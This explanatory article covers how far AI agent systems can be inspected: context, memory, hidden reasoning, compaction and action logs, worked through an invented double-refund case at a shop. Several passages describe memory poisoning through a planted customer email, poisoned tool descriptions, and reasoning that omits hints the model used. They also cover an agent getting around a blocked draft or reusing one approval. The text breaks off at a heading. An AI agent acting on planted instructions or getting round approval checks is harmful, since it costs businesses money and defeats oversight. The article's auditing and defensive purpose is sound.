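# Inspectability of AI agent systems: state, action replay and permissions

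## What is there to inspect in an AI agent system?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools to act on other systems, for example to edit files, search a database, send email or pay out money. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle office work. An agent system is inspectable when someone other than its builder can find out, without much effort, what information the agent is acting on, what it has done and what it is able to do. The same questions apply to ordinary software, but there a developer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance. An agent's model chooses each step based on the text it has just received, so reading the program is not enough to find out what the agent did.

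### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and returns text. On its own it cannot open a file or issue a refund, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, provides these abilities. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts as harness all code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. According to *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, the harness mediates between the model's output and any outside action, maintains state between model calls, limits which actions the model can take, and keeps memory, observations and recovery outside the model. Anthropic's glossary for its programming agent Claude Code, for example, identifies Claude as the model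 and Claude Code as the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness takes the user's request, builds a prompt around it and sends that to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

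A model's context is the text it receives at one step, and the user writes only a small part of it. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of the sandbox (the restricted area where its commands run), any instructions from the user's settings file, further instructions that the harness gathers from several places, and a note of the current folder. Claude Code also adds its own messages during a session. Every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the harness eventually replaces the older part of the context with something shorter, which engineers call compaction.

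Some information remains available after a run, which is one execution of an agent on one task. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts without the earlier conversation, but the harness loads a file of the user's standing instructions and up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a file of notes that Claude wrote for itself in previous sessions. A correction that a user made on Monday can therefore affect what the agent does on Thursday, even if nobody mentions it again.

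Tools access other systems with credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens those systems use to recognise a caller. A payment company that receives a refund request with a shop's valid key has little reason to care whether a clerk or an agent sent it. What an agent can do therefore depends at least as much on its tools and keys as on its instructions. When Claude Code runs in a user's terminal, it has access to any command the user could run. In Codex, as Bolin points out, the sandbox covers only the built-in command tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

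### State, action record and permissions

An agent's state is everything that can influence its next action: the current context, stored memory, files, pending work and settings. People inspect the state to learn what the agent was acting on. What they find applies only to a particular moment, because each tool result changes the context. The state may also be spread across several places, with some parts on the user's machine and others held by the company that runs the model.

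The action record shows what the agent did during a run. It stores each tool call with its arguments (the exact values passed to the tool), its result, its time, and any approval and who gave it. The record exists only if someone built the harness to keep it. Liu treats storing this sequence as one of the basic design choices in a harness, since it determines whether anyone can later reconstruct the agent's behaviour.

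Permissions concern what the agent could have done. Its effective permissions, meaning what its credentials, tools and surroundings in fact let it do, may differ from those in its settings. A record of past actions can't settle what the agent could have done, because that includes actions it never took. For example, an agent may have issued five hundred small refunds without a mistake while holding a key that could empty the account.

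A finding about one of these often can't be interpreted without the others. If the record shows a payment with no approval, an inspector needs the permission rules to tell whether it required one, and the state at that moment to tell whether the model had the rule in its context. Users also seem to consider these questions together. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an action was allowed, whether it matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

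### An invented example: the double refund

In an invented example, a small online shop uses an agent to answer customer email. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds through the shop's payment company. The shop's rules require a human to approve any refund above $100. A customer asks for a refund on a $140 order. The agent refunds the order twice, and $280 leaves the shop's account. The owner finds out from the account statement.

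No undo button exists for this. Claude Code, for instance, takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so that the user can go back, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases. The owner can ask the customer to return $140, and would also want to know:

- What did the agent's instructions and the customer's email contain at the moment of each refund?
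- When the second refund went out, did the agent's context still include the result of the first?
- Did the model request two refunds, or did it request one and some other piece of software send the request again?
- Did anyone approve a refund? If so, who, when, and for one payment or for both?
- Was the $100 rule a sentence in the agent's instructions, or a check in the refund tool that the agent could not get round?
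- Would the agent's credentials have let it refund $1,400, or pay someone who had never placed an order?
- Has the same thing happened with other orders?
- Could anyone have changed the record since, and does another party hold a copy?

Liu lists repeated actions after an interruption among the common failures of long-running agents, and recommends designing any tool that changes shared data so that a repeated request does not duplicate the effect.

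*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) offers a more general list of seven questions that a reader should be able to answer about any consequential action. They include who delegated the action and when that authority expires, which tool call produced the consequence, what condition pauses the agent before it acts, and who may challenge the outcome and with what remedy. The paper recommends asking them about a whole class of actions before deployment, and again about the individual action after an event. The shop owner could have asked about the $100 check and what the payment key could do before the agent answered its first email.

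### Logs, audit trails and early work on agents

Operating systems kept records of what programs did long before agents existed. Linux, for example, can log system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or contacts another machine. Organisations that handle money keep audit trails, which tie each transaction to a person and a time. Computer scientists have also worked on logs that reveal tampering. Crosby and Wallach published efficient data structures for such logs in 2009, and Certificate Transparency uses append-only public logs to protect the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

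System-call logs cannot connect the calls they record to meaningful agent-level actions, according to *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records of agent actions on a user's own computer. In the shop, such a log might hold thousands of file reads and network connections but no entry labelled "refund".

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the problem for agents. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assesses three ways of getting it. Agent identifiers mark an output, such as a purchase, as the work of an agent or of one particular agent. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens so that the company running the agent can step in, and it does not require storing the activity. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs so that investigators can trace the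 cause of an incident. Much of the paper concerns regulators and the public, who need to know how far society relies on agents and whom to hold responsible for harm. The shop owner needs only an account of one system and one order, but still faces a trade-off the paper describes. More detailed logs are more useful, but they also cost more to keep, take more expertise to analyse and raise greater privacy concerns.

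A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) noted that developers can design agents, unlike human employees, to produce detailed records of their activities automatically. But visibility remained limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. In 2026, Liu compared more than a dozen agent systems and frameworks and found that many had converged on similar designs. They differed most on points that outsiders cannot see, including how many permission checks apply to each tool call, whether auditors can read the summaries that compaction produces, and whether the stored record of a run survives a software upgrade.

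### Neighbouring terms

Observability means that an operator can watch a running system through monitoring software. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring can show that something happened without showing whether it broke a rule or who was responsible. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to settle both questions. The paper breaks auditability into five conditions, ranging from whether the record includes the action at all to whether anyone could have altered it. Auditability serves the goal of accountability, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility. Research on a model's internal computations examines how the numbers inside the network produce an output, but an operator can learn what text the model received and what it did next without opening the network.

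*Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), uses "inspectable" in a more technical sense. It describes code as inspectable because code exposes intermediate computation as structured traces that the harness can read, store and act on. A trace that suits a program in this way may be useless to a person such as a shopkeeper.

The clearest difference between inspectability and auditability is that inspectability limits the time and computing power a check can take. Nian and colleagues measure the time and computing power needed to verify a record but leave that measure out of their test of auditability, so a system can pass even when checking it is slow and takes a lot of computing power. Such a system would not meet the definition of inspectability.

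### What makes inspection cheap

The shop owner could probably settle most of the questions about the double refund with a court order and a team of engineers, if somebody had kept the evidence. But $280 does not justify that, and the owner needs answers in an afternoon. Inspectability is a matter of degree, because there is no agreed figure for "low cost" and a sensible figure would rise with the stakes. It also depends on who is inspecting, since a supplier's engineers may easily inspect a system that the shop renting it can barely inspect at all.

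People other than the owner and the supplier may also want to inspect the system. If the shop takes $140 back from a customer's card, the customer has reason to ask what happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, includes such people in its definition, which requires that the records be readable both by the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, and by those whom the deployment recognises as entitled to contest the action. On this view, an affected person still has a claim to an answer even if the principal cannot reconstruct what the agent weighed.

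Access varies just as much. Chan and colleagues note that the company operating an agent can by default see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, although it may choose not to store them, while a tool provider sees only the traffic that involves its own service. In the example, the payment company could confirm two refunds of $140 but would not know what instructions preceded them. If another firm runs the agent, the owner sees only what that firm's product displays.

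Inspection also takes time and skill. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. A programmer can search that file in minutes, but many other people would not know how to find it. Inspection can be difficult even for experts. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, complained that existing harnesses insert text that their interfaces never show, and that "basically no harness" let him inspect every aspect of his interactions with the model, so he wrote his own. That is one developer's experience from late 2025, but few customers of an agent product would have the skill and motive to do the same. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted how closely they watched an agent based on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had left.

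The last difficulty is that an inspector who can read the agent's record may still have to trust the agent's account of what happened. *AgentSpy* (2026) argues that an agent's record of its own run is evidence only as far as the agent is cooperative, and that it is incomplete even then, because its smallest unit is a single action. If the agent starts a script, the record can show that the script ran but miss the files it opened. AgentSpy observes from the operating system, where it logs every program started, file accessed and outside machine contacted, without relying on the agent. This removes one reason for distrust, but as with system-call logs, somebody has to work out what the events amounted to. Similarly, the agent cannot edit the shop's account statement, which proves that $280 left the account but does not give the reason.

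## How much of an agent's state can be seen?

Two of the shop owner's questions are about state: what text the agent had at each refund, and whether its context still held the result of the first refund when it issued the second. To answer them, an inspector has to reconstruct the text that the model received at a given step. Some of that text comes from readable files on the user's disk, some exists only inside the harness, and some is stored on the user's machine in an encrypted form that only the provider can read.

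### What the model receives

In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a Claude Code session, the harness loads about 7,850 tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text) before the user types anything, and none of them appears in the user's terminal. The largest item is the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, at 4,200 tokens. The project's instruction file adds 1,800, and the rest covers the user's general preferences, Claude's notes to itself, the names of available tools and details of the machine. The user's request then adds 45. These figures are representative rather than measured.

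A user who knows where to look can easily find much of this. The instruction file and the notes are ordinary text files, and the `/context` command gives a live breakdown of what the context holds and which of these files loaded. The system prompt is harder to read because it ships inside the program, but outsiders have extracted it. *Claude Code Context Management Research* (lin-guanguo, 2026) counted more than 65 files that make up the prompt and more than 20 templates for reminders that the harness inserts during a session. Such an extraction goes out of date quickly, as Anthropic (2026) lists changes to Claude Code under five dates between 3 and 10 November. Pi, the harness that Zechner wrote for himself, keeps the context visible.

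Tool descriptions also reach the model as text, and they may come from outside the vendor. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which each tool's operator supplies its description. The operator can change that description between runs. Claude Code loads only the names of these tools at the start and fetches a full description when a task needs it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, cites recent work showing that poisoned tool descriptions can cause unsafe or covert behaviour.

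The harness keeps adding text to the model's context during a session. When Claude opens a file, the terminal shows one line with the file's name, while the model receives the contents (2,400 tokens in the simulation's first example). Some rule files load automatically alongside certain folders, and the user sees that a rule loaded but not its contents. Hooks, small programs that a user or organisation sets to run on particular events, can add text to the context without showing anything on screen.

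An inspector can't assume that a person typed the text labelled "user". Claude Code delivers the project's instruction file as a user message, and Anthropic's API presents tool results as user messages. Since November 2026, text that an extension attaches to a prompt has also stayed in the user's turn.

A complete copy of what the harness sent may still differ from what the model received. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's interface removes reasoning from earlier turns for some older models and drops reasoning that the chosen model can't read. It gives no error message in either case. With OpenAI's interface, a developer can send only the newest message and a reference to the previous response, and OpenAI's server supplies the rest of the history. The developer's log then doesn't contain the full input. Developers who want to keep the whole history themselves can switch off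 OpenAI's storage and send the history with each request.

The main agent can start a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context, to do part of a task. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude writes a 120-token assignment for a sub-agent, which reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The user sees that a sub-agent started and that a result came back, but not the assignment or the files. The sub-agent does not receive the earlier conversation or the main agent's notes, so it may lack a rule that the user stated there. In November 2026, Anthropic added a list to Claude Code from which users can reopen finished sub-agents.

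Anyone with access to the disk can open an agent's working files. But a file may have changed since the agent read it, and the agent may have received only part of it. Agents also write scripts, tests and temporary tools for their own use. An inspector who looks only at the files the user asked for would miss these, which Fu and colleagues count as a distinct and relatively underexplored part of an agent system.

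The table covers Claude Code, and adds OpenAI's developer interface where it works differently.

| Layer | Location | What a user can read | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Inside the harness program | Nothing on screen, though outsiders have extracted versions | The vendor, with any update. The user can add text |
| Tool descriptions | The harness and outside tool servers | Nothing on screen at the start of a session | The vendor and the operators of outside tools |
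| Text the harness inserts | The harness, rule files and hooks | A one-line notice or nothing | The vendor, the user, the organisation and makers of extensions |
| Conversation and tool results | A text file on the user's machine | Everything in the file, but often only one line per action on screen | Anyone who can edit the file. The harness deletes old ones |
| Reasoning text | An encrypted field in each response | Nothing by default, or a summary on request | Nobody outside the provider, because the interface checks returned blocks |
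| Compacted history | Claude Code: a summary in the context. OpenAI: an encrypted item | Claude Code: a notice on screen. OpenAI: nothing of the item's contents | The model that writes it. With Anthropic, the user can give instructions |
| Long-term memory | Text files on the user's machine | Everything | The user, the agent and any program with access to the folder |
| Working files | The user's disk | Everything, in its current version | The user, the agent and other programs |
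| Sub-agent contexts | Separate contexts that the harness manages | A brief notice and the result, or more on reopening the sub-agent | The main agent writes the assignment. The sub-agent's own work adds the rest |
| State on the provider's servers | The provider | Whatever the provider's interface returns | The provider, and the developer within the limits of the interface |

### Memory in files, databases and provider services

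An error in an agent's long-term memory can affect every later run. Claude Code keeps the agent's notes as plain-text Markdown files in a folder for each project. Claude decides what to save: facts about the user, corrections the user has made, the state of ongoing work, and where to find information elsewhere. When it saves notes, the interface shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories". The `/memory` command opens the folder, and the user can correct or delete a note in any text editor.

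Even so, a note in the folder may not have reached the model, because only the start of the index file loads automatically and Claude opens the detailed notes when it judges them relevant. An inspector therefore needs the record of the run to find out which notes Claude opened.

Suppose a customer's email to the shop contains the sentence "trade customers get refunds without approval", and the agent saves this as a fact about the business. Chen and colleagues call this memory poisoning, in which someone corrupts stored state that then influences later behaviour. With plain files, the owner can search the folder for "refund", find the note and see when it was last changed, which Claude Code records for most notes. The owner can then open that day's transcript and find the email that the note came from. But Claude Code deletes transcripts after a set period and keeps memory files until someone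 removes them. Once the transcript is deleted, the owner can still find the false note but can no longer trace it to the email.

Version control stores every past version of a file and shows who changed each line and when, so files kept under it are easier to trace. Teams often keep a project's instruction file under version control. The agent's own notes sit outside the project folder, so the project's version control doesn't cover them.

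Other agents keep memories in a database, often with a vector index. The software converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieves the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the current request. Claude Code instead reads its memory with ordinary file tools, according to *Claude Code Memory*, a guide from the software vendor Vectorize. Vector retrieval suits large collections, where a simple word search would miss relevant entries that use different words, but it makes inspection harder. Users need a query tool or an export to read the entries. To correct an entry, the software must change the text and recalculate its numbers, or searches will continue to match the old wording. Deletion has to cover the index, the original text and any summary derived from it.

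A planted entry in such an index can also go unnoticed for a long time, because the agent retrieves it only when a request resembles it. The owner could test a hundred ordinary customer questions and never retrieve the sentence about trade customers. To find it, the owner would have to read a full export or guess the subject. A useful index would record which run and document each entry came from, so that the owner could list everything that came from customer emails.

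When a provider's service stores an agent's memory, the user can read, correct and delete only what the provider's interface allows. A page that lists saved facts might be easier for a non-technical user to work with than a folder of text files. But the user has to trust that the list is complete, that the service uses nothing else from past conversations, and that deleted entries no longer affect answers. The user can test whether a deletion worked by asking the agent about the deleted fact, but a single "I don't know" is weak evidence.

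None of these formats prevents a planted memory, and research offers little help in detecting one. Chen and colleagues found the literature relatively mature in describing attacks but weak on the integrity of persistent memory. Of the 50 papers they reviewed, 37 were preprints.

### Reasoning text that users cannot read

Many current models write intermediate text, which Anthropic calls thinking, before they answer or act. This text affects later steps as well as the next one, because the harness sends it back to the model along with the tool results. It is therefore part of the agent's state, and for most users it is the least visible part.

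Anthropic's interface returns reasoning in a block with two parts, a text field and a signature. The signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer can't read it but has to send it back unchanged so that the server can decrypt it and restore the reasoning for the model's next step. On the newest models, the text field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. No setting returns the full text. With a third option, still in testing, the user receives only summaries of the short progress updates that the model writes for the person watching.

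In 2025 Anthropic still returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7, but users of the Claude 4 models received summaries and had to contact its sales team for the full text. OpenAI also offers reasoning summaries, which developers can request in concise or detailed form, according to documentation from Pydantic, whose software connects to OpenAI's models.

The local record of a run omits whatever the interface withholds. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs on his own machine to read Claude's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. The reasoning is encrypted, and Anthropic holds the key. The encrypted reasoning may also stop being usable as state. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model, Mythos 5.2, can read encrypted blocks from Fable 5.2, so a user who switches from it to any other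 model loses the earlier reasoning. In November 2026, Anthropic also removed a fix that had preserved reasoning in conversations begun on older versions of Claude Code, so resuming one of them can now drop it.

Anthropic says that returning an empty field lets the answer start sooner, since the server does not have to send the reasoning first. It says summaries preserve the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". Some users suspect that the main purpose is to stop competitors from training their own models on the reasoning text.

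In early 2026 the change to Claude Code led to a public dispute. A user had analysed his stored sessions and concluded that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that a new setting hid reasoning from the interface "since most people don't look at it". Hiding it also reduced delay by removing the need for summaries. He said that the setting did not affect the reasoning itself, that users could turn summaries back on, and that the missing text in local transcripts had probably distorted the analysis. He added that two other changes could have affected the amount of reasoning. In February the model began to decide for itself how long to think, and in March the default effort level fell to medium.

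The user still maintained that Anthropic had cut reasoning to roughly a tenth and hidden it so that nobody would notice. The transcripts could not settle this because they no longer contained the reasoning text. Anthropic bills developers who pay by the token for the full reasoning even when it returns none of it, so they can estimate the reasoning's length from the gap between billed and visible tokens, but they can't tell what it contained. Summaries remain off by default in Claude Code, which shows a collapsed stub instead.

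### What reasoning text can establish

If the shop owner could read the reasoning before the second refund, it might appear to explain the refund but not give the real cause. Researchers call reasoning that gives the real cause faithful. In 2025 Anthropic tested models' faithfulness by giving them questions with hints about the answer. The researchers checked that the models had used the hints, then counted how often the reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%, according to a passage from the study that a commenter quoted under bcherny's post.

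In most cases, then, something influenced the answer and left no trace in the text. An inspector therefore can't rule out a factor just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. An instruction hidden in a customer's email may have caused a refund even if the agent's reasoning never refers to it. The count covers only omissions, so it doesn't measure how often the reasons a model gives are the real ones. The result may also depend on the task, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down but has more need to write out the steps of a long calculation.

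Both models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Outsiders can't properly repeat the test on the newest Claude models because they can't obtain the full reasoning. They could count how often the summaries mention a hint, but if a summary doesn't mention it, either the reasoning model or the summarising model might have left it out.

Reasoning text is still useful for spotting possible problems. One user in the same discussion runs software that interrupts the agent when particular words, such as "pragmatic", appear in Claude's reasoning. Another notices from the reasoning when he has left something out of his instructions. A third has often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then take the correct action anyway. These are anecdotes, but like the test result, they suggest that the text often points to a problem without reliably explaining the action.

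A model's written reasoning can provide stronger evidence of what the model had received than of why it acted. Suppose an agent paid the same refund twice, and its reasoning before the second payment included the reference number of the first. The model could hardly have guessed that number, so the first refund's confirmation must still have been available to it in some form. That would rule out the agent having lost track of the first payment, whatever its reason for paying again.

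### What compaction removes

Compaction changes the state more drastically than any other routine step. In Claude Code, the model writes a structured summary that replaces the conversation. According to Anthropic, the summary covers the user's requests, important technical ideas, files and code, errors and their fixes, unfinished tasks and current work. Full tool outputs and earlier reasoning disappear from the context. The terminal shows a notice that compaction happened but does not show the summary. The harness then reloads the startup material and up to five recently modified files, but if a file exceeds 5,000 tokens, the model receives only its location.

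An agent's context can change even when neither the agent nor the user does anything. In October 2026 Anthropic extended a feature called idle compaction to its desktop application and to a widely used code editor. If a user leaves a conversation of 200,000 tokens or more unattended, the harness summarises it and may use the summary as the agent's context when the user returns.

Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models can have the server write the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a block containing the summary, after which the interface drops all earlier messages. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends that developers write their own summarisation instructions when the default summary omits something a later step needs. To do this, developers have to know in advance what that step will need.

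OpenAI's version produces an encrypted item that OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to the company's description, quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a discussion on its developer forum, user messages stay word for word, while the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning go into the encrypted item. OpenAI notes that the design works for customers who do not allow it to retain their data. The customer stores the item and sends it back, so the server needs no copy. That is a good reason for the customer to carry the state, but it doesn't explain why the customer can't also have a readable version.

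The encrypted item may hold more than history. If a developer gives the agent a new tool mid-conversation, automatic compaction stores the tool's description inside the item, and the model can go on calling the tool. Someone reading a later request would then find no mention of a tool the agent can use.

Compaction changes what the model receives, but a harness can still keep the full conversation on disk. OpenAI advises developers that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small. A developer who does this without a separate log has no readable copy of what the agent did. Evaluators also have to choose how to compact conversations. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute, lists both the software's own compaction methods and the providers', and describes the providers'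 output as a provider-specific representation.

### How the second refund could look correct

Compaction can produce the double refund without any error of reasoning by the model. The sequence might run as follows:

1. The agent checks the $140 order and requests a refund. The payment tool returns a line that confirms it, with a reference number.
2. The agent answers many other emails, and the context approaches its limit.
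3. The harness compacts the context. The summary records that the customer asked for a refund and that the order qualifies, but omits the line of confirmation.
4. The customer writes again to ask where the money is.
5. The model receives the summary and the new email. It finds a valid request and no sign of a payment, so it requests the refund.

Given that context, the second request is the right one. If the owner could read the agent's reasoning, they would probably read that the order qualified and that no refund had gone out, which could be a faithful account of why the agent acted. To find the fault, the owner would have to compare the payments in the action record with the text the model had at step 5.

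How easily the owner can make that comparison depends on the form of compaction. With a readable summary, the owner can see that the confirmation is missing. With OpenAI's encrypted item, the customer's request may stay in plain text because it is a user message, while the confirmation, a tool result, is encrypted so that nobody outside OpenAI can read it. The owner could then see the request for money but not whether the model still had the evidence of payment.

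The owner's engineer could send the encrypted item back to the model and ask whether the refund had gone out. A "no" would support the theory that compaction lost the confirmation but would not prove it, because the model might overlook a fact that the item contains or answer differently on another attempt.

The confirmation could also be lost even if the context isn't summarized. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that clear old tool results from the context once the agent no longer needs them. A payment confirmation is a tool result, so a rule based on age would treat it the same as an outdated search result.

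Compaction might also explain why nobody approved either refund. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compacting, so a $100 limit written there would return to the context. If the owner had mentioned the limit only in conversation, it would be lost unless the summary included it. It would be safer for the refund tool itself to refuse unapproved amounts above $100 and to check with the payment company whether the order already has a refund before it pays, so that neither check depends on the model.

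## What must a record of an agent's actions contain, and why believe it?

The shop owner needs the agent's action record to judge the double refund. Suppose the agent's supplier sends the record as a file with several thousand entries. The file may lack the facts needed to settle the matter. The supplier may also be at fault, and it alone has controlled the file since the day of the refunds.

Nian and colleagues address both problems, starting from a similar case. A company's agent reads customer records, then drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. An auditor's verdict must cover five things: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each requires something different of the record, and these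 requirements are the paper's five conditions for auditability.

### Five conditions for a usable record

| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Average share of the necessary fields that each recorded action keeps |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows. Number of steps, or length of time, in the missing phases |
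| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record. Delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task. Average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A four-level scale of protection. Time needed to verify the whole record |

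Each condition has two measures because a record can do well on one and badly on the other. If the shop's record lists both refunds, it covers 100% of them. But if reconstructing a refund takes the order number, the amount, the recipient and the payment company's response, and each entry holds only the order number, the record contains 25% of what the owner needs.

A run has phases, such as an attempt, a refusal, a retry and an approval. In the email case, the record might show the database query and the sent email, but omit that a rule blocked the first draft, that the agent tried again with different wording and that a person approved the new version. Without those phases, the auditor can't tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent got around a rule. In the shop case, the record might omit that the connection dropped after the first refund and that an automatic retry followed. The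 owner would need that information to find out whether the model issued two refund requests or other software repeated a single one. Even when a record scores well on phases, a missing approval is ambiguous, because either nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

Responsibility for an action can pass through several components. For example, the main agent may hand a complaint to a sub-agent, which picks a third-party add-on, which calls the payment company. A record that names only the add-on shows which component made the call but not what led to it.

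A run counts as auditable when its record reaches a threshold on the main measures. The paper leaves each deployment to set its own thresholds and gives no guidance on how, so two auditors could apply the definition to the same deployment and disagree about whether its runs are auditable. The paper also argues only informally that five conditions are enough.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

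An auditor who checks a rule against a record can find that the run complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record can't decide. Nian and colleagues prove that the record can't decide a rule if any field the rule requires is missing from all the recorded steps that could bear on it. This follows because a decision requires every such field to appear somewhere in those steps.

For the shop's rule on refunds above $100, F contains the amount and the approval. Suppose the record reads:

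- 10:02, refund, order 1187, $140, succeeded
- 15:40, refund, order 1187, $140, succeeded

The supplier did not include an approval field in the format, so the harness writes the same two lines whether the owner approved both refunds on a phone or nobody approved anything. Any method that reads only those lines must give the same answer in both cases, and a definite answer would be wrong in one of them. More entries in the same format wouldn't help.

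The proposition is slightly too strict for conditional rules like this one. If the record held only $30 refunds, an auditor could see that the rule never applied, even without an approval field. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that a record with all the fields will decide the case. An approval logged at 10:01 might cover one payment or both. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent can use a single human approval several times when it retries a step or resumes after a crash, so their proposed record stores the approval's number and how many times the agent has used it. If the owner had approved one payment, a count of two would reveal the fault.

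All of this concerns rules that a program can check mechanically. A rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify a customer" depends on the meaning of the text, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules for future research.

### Approvals and times in existing logs

Approvals are easy to record, but the agent logs that researchers work with rarely contain them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of agent runs from security research. They found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. All three collections had the order of the calls, but none had real timestamps. Shah and Kathrotia (November 2026) cite this result as a reason to redesign agent records.

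Kekatos and colleagues then checked the runs against five general rules, such as "a deletion needs an earlier approval". Because the logs held almost no approvals, the rules flagged nearly every deletion, payment or outgoing message. In AgentDojo they caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. A list of suspicious keywords would have given the same verdicts. The logs also did not record times, so the researchers wrote their own to test a rule with a deadline. The same data export passed when consent had come 12 hours earlier and failed when it had come 48 hours earlier.

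The result applies to test collections, and companies may keep better logs. AgentDojo could not have contained approvals, because the user sends only one message in each run, at the start. The researchers also looked at τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. But that permission appears only as ordinary conversation, so an auditor has to work out what a phrase like "yes, go ahead" refers to.

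Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and a label for the source's trust level. According to the paper, the harness has this information when it calls a tool, so recording it would add little overhead.

### Which formats meet the conditions

Many monitoring products use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for describing what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that can point to the operation that started it. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommended recording a tool's name and the call's identifier, but made recording its arguments optional. In the shop, a default span would therefore show that the refund tool ran and when, but not how much it paid or for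 which order.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation it belongs to. Messages and system instructions were optional, and the document included a warning that messages probably contain personal data. It had no field for an approval or for the person who authorised the agent. The conventions are also unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they still had no official release on 21 August.

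In Shah and Kathrotia's more ambitious format, the harness writes a record whenever it moves information, which includes reading a tool result, compacting the context, saving a memory, acting, and delegating to a sub-agent. For compaction, the record lists the identifiers that the summary kept or dropped. If the summary of the shop's conversation lost the reference number of the first refund, a program could find the loss from the record without a model's help.

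| Condition | OpenTelemetry, April 2026 | Twelve fields of Kekatos and colleagues | Record of Shah and Kathrotia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Tool name and call identifier. Arguments are optional | Tool, action, object and recipient | Tool and arguments |
| Lifecycle coverage | Model calls, tool calls, searches and agent starts | Session, with state before and after each event | Eight kinds of transfer, including compaction, rollback and delegation |
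| Policy checkability | Times, but no approvals | Times and approval number | Times, approval number, number of uses and results of checks |
| Responsibility attribution | Agent's identity and the operation that started it | Actor | Component that acted and the responsible principal |
| Evidence integrity | None | None | Hash chain |

To test the format, Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 multi-step tasks and planted faults in half of them. Their format revealed 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms. Records in the OpenTelemetry style revealed 23.3% and wrongly flagged 35% of the fault-free runs, while a log of only tool calls revealed 16.7% with no false alarms. Because the researchers chose both the faults and the fields in the format, the test mainly shows that the format records what they designed it to record. They have not tried it on live agents in production.

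Kuan's open-source package halo-record is simpler and stores one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. As Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains, the package never stores raw arguments. It keeps a hash of each value (a short fingerprint computed from the content) and a summary with personal data and secrets removed. This protects customers but could recreate the undecidable case, because an auditor could not apply the $100 rule if the summary left out the refund's amount.

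### From an append-only log to an outside witness

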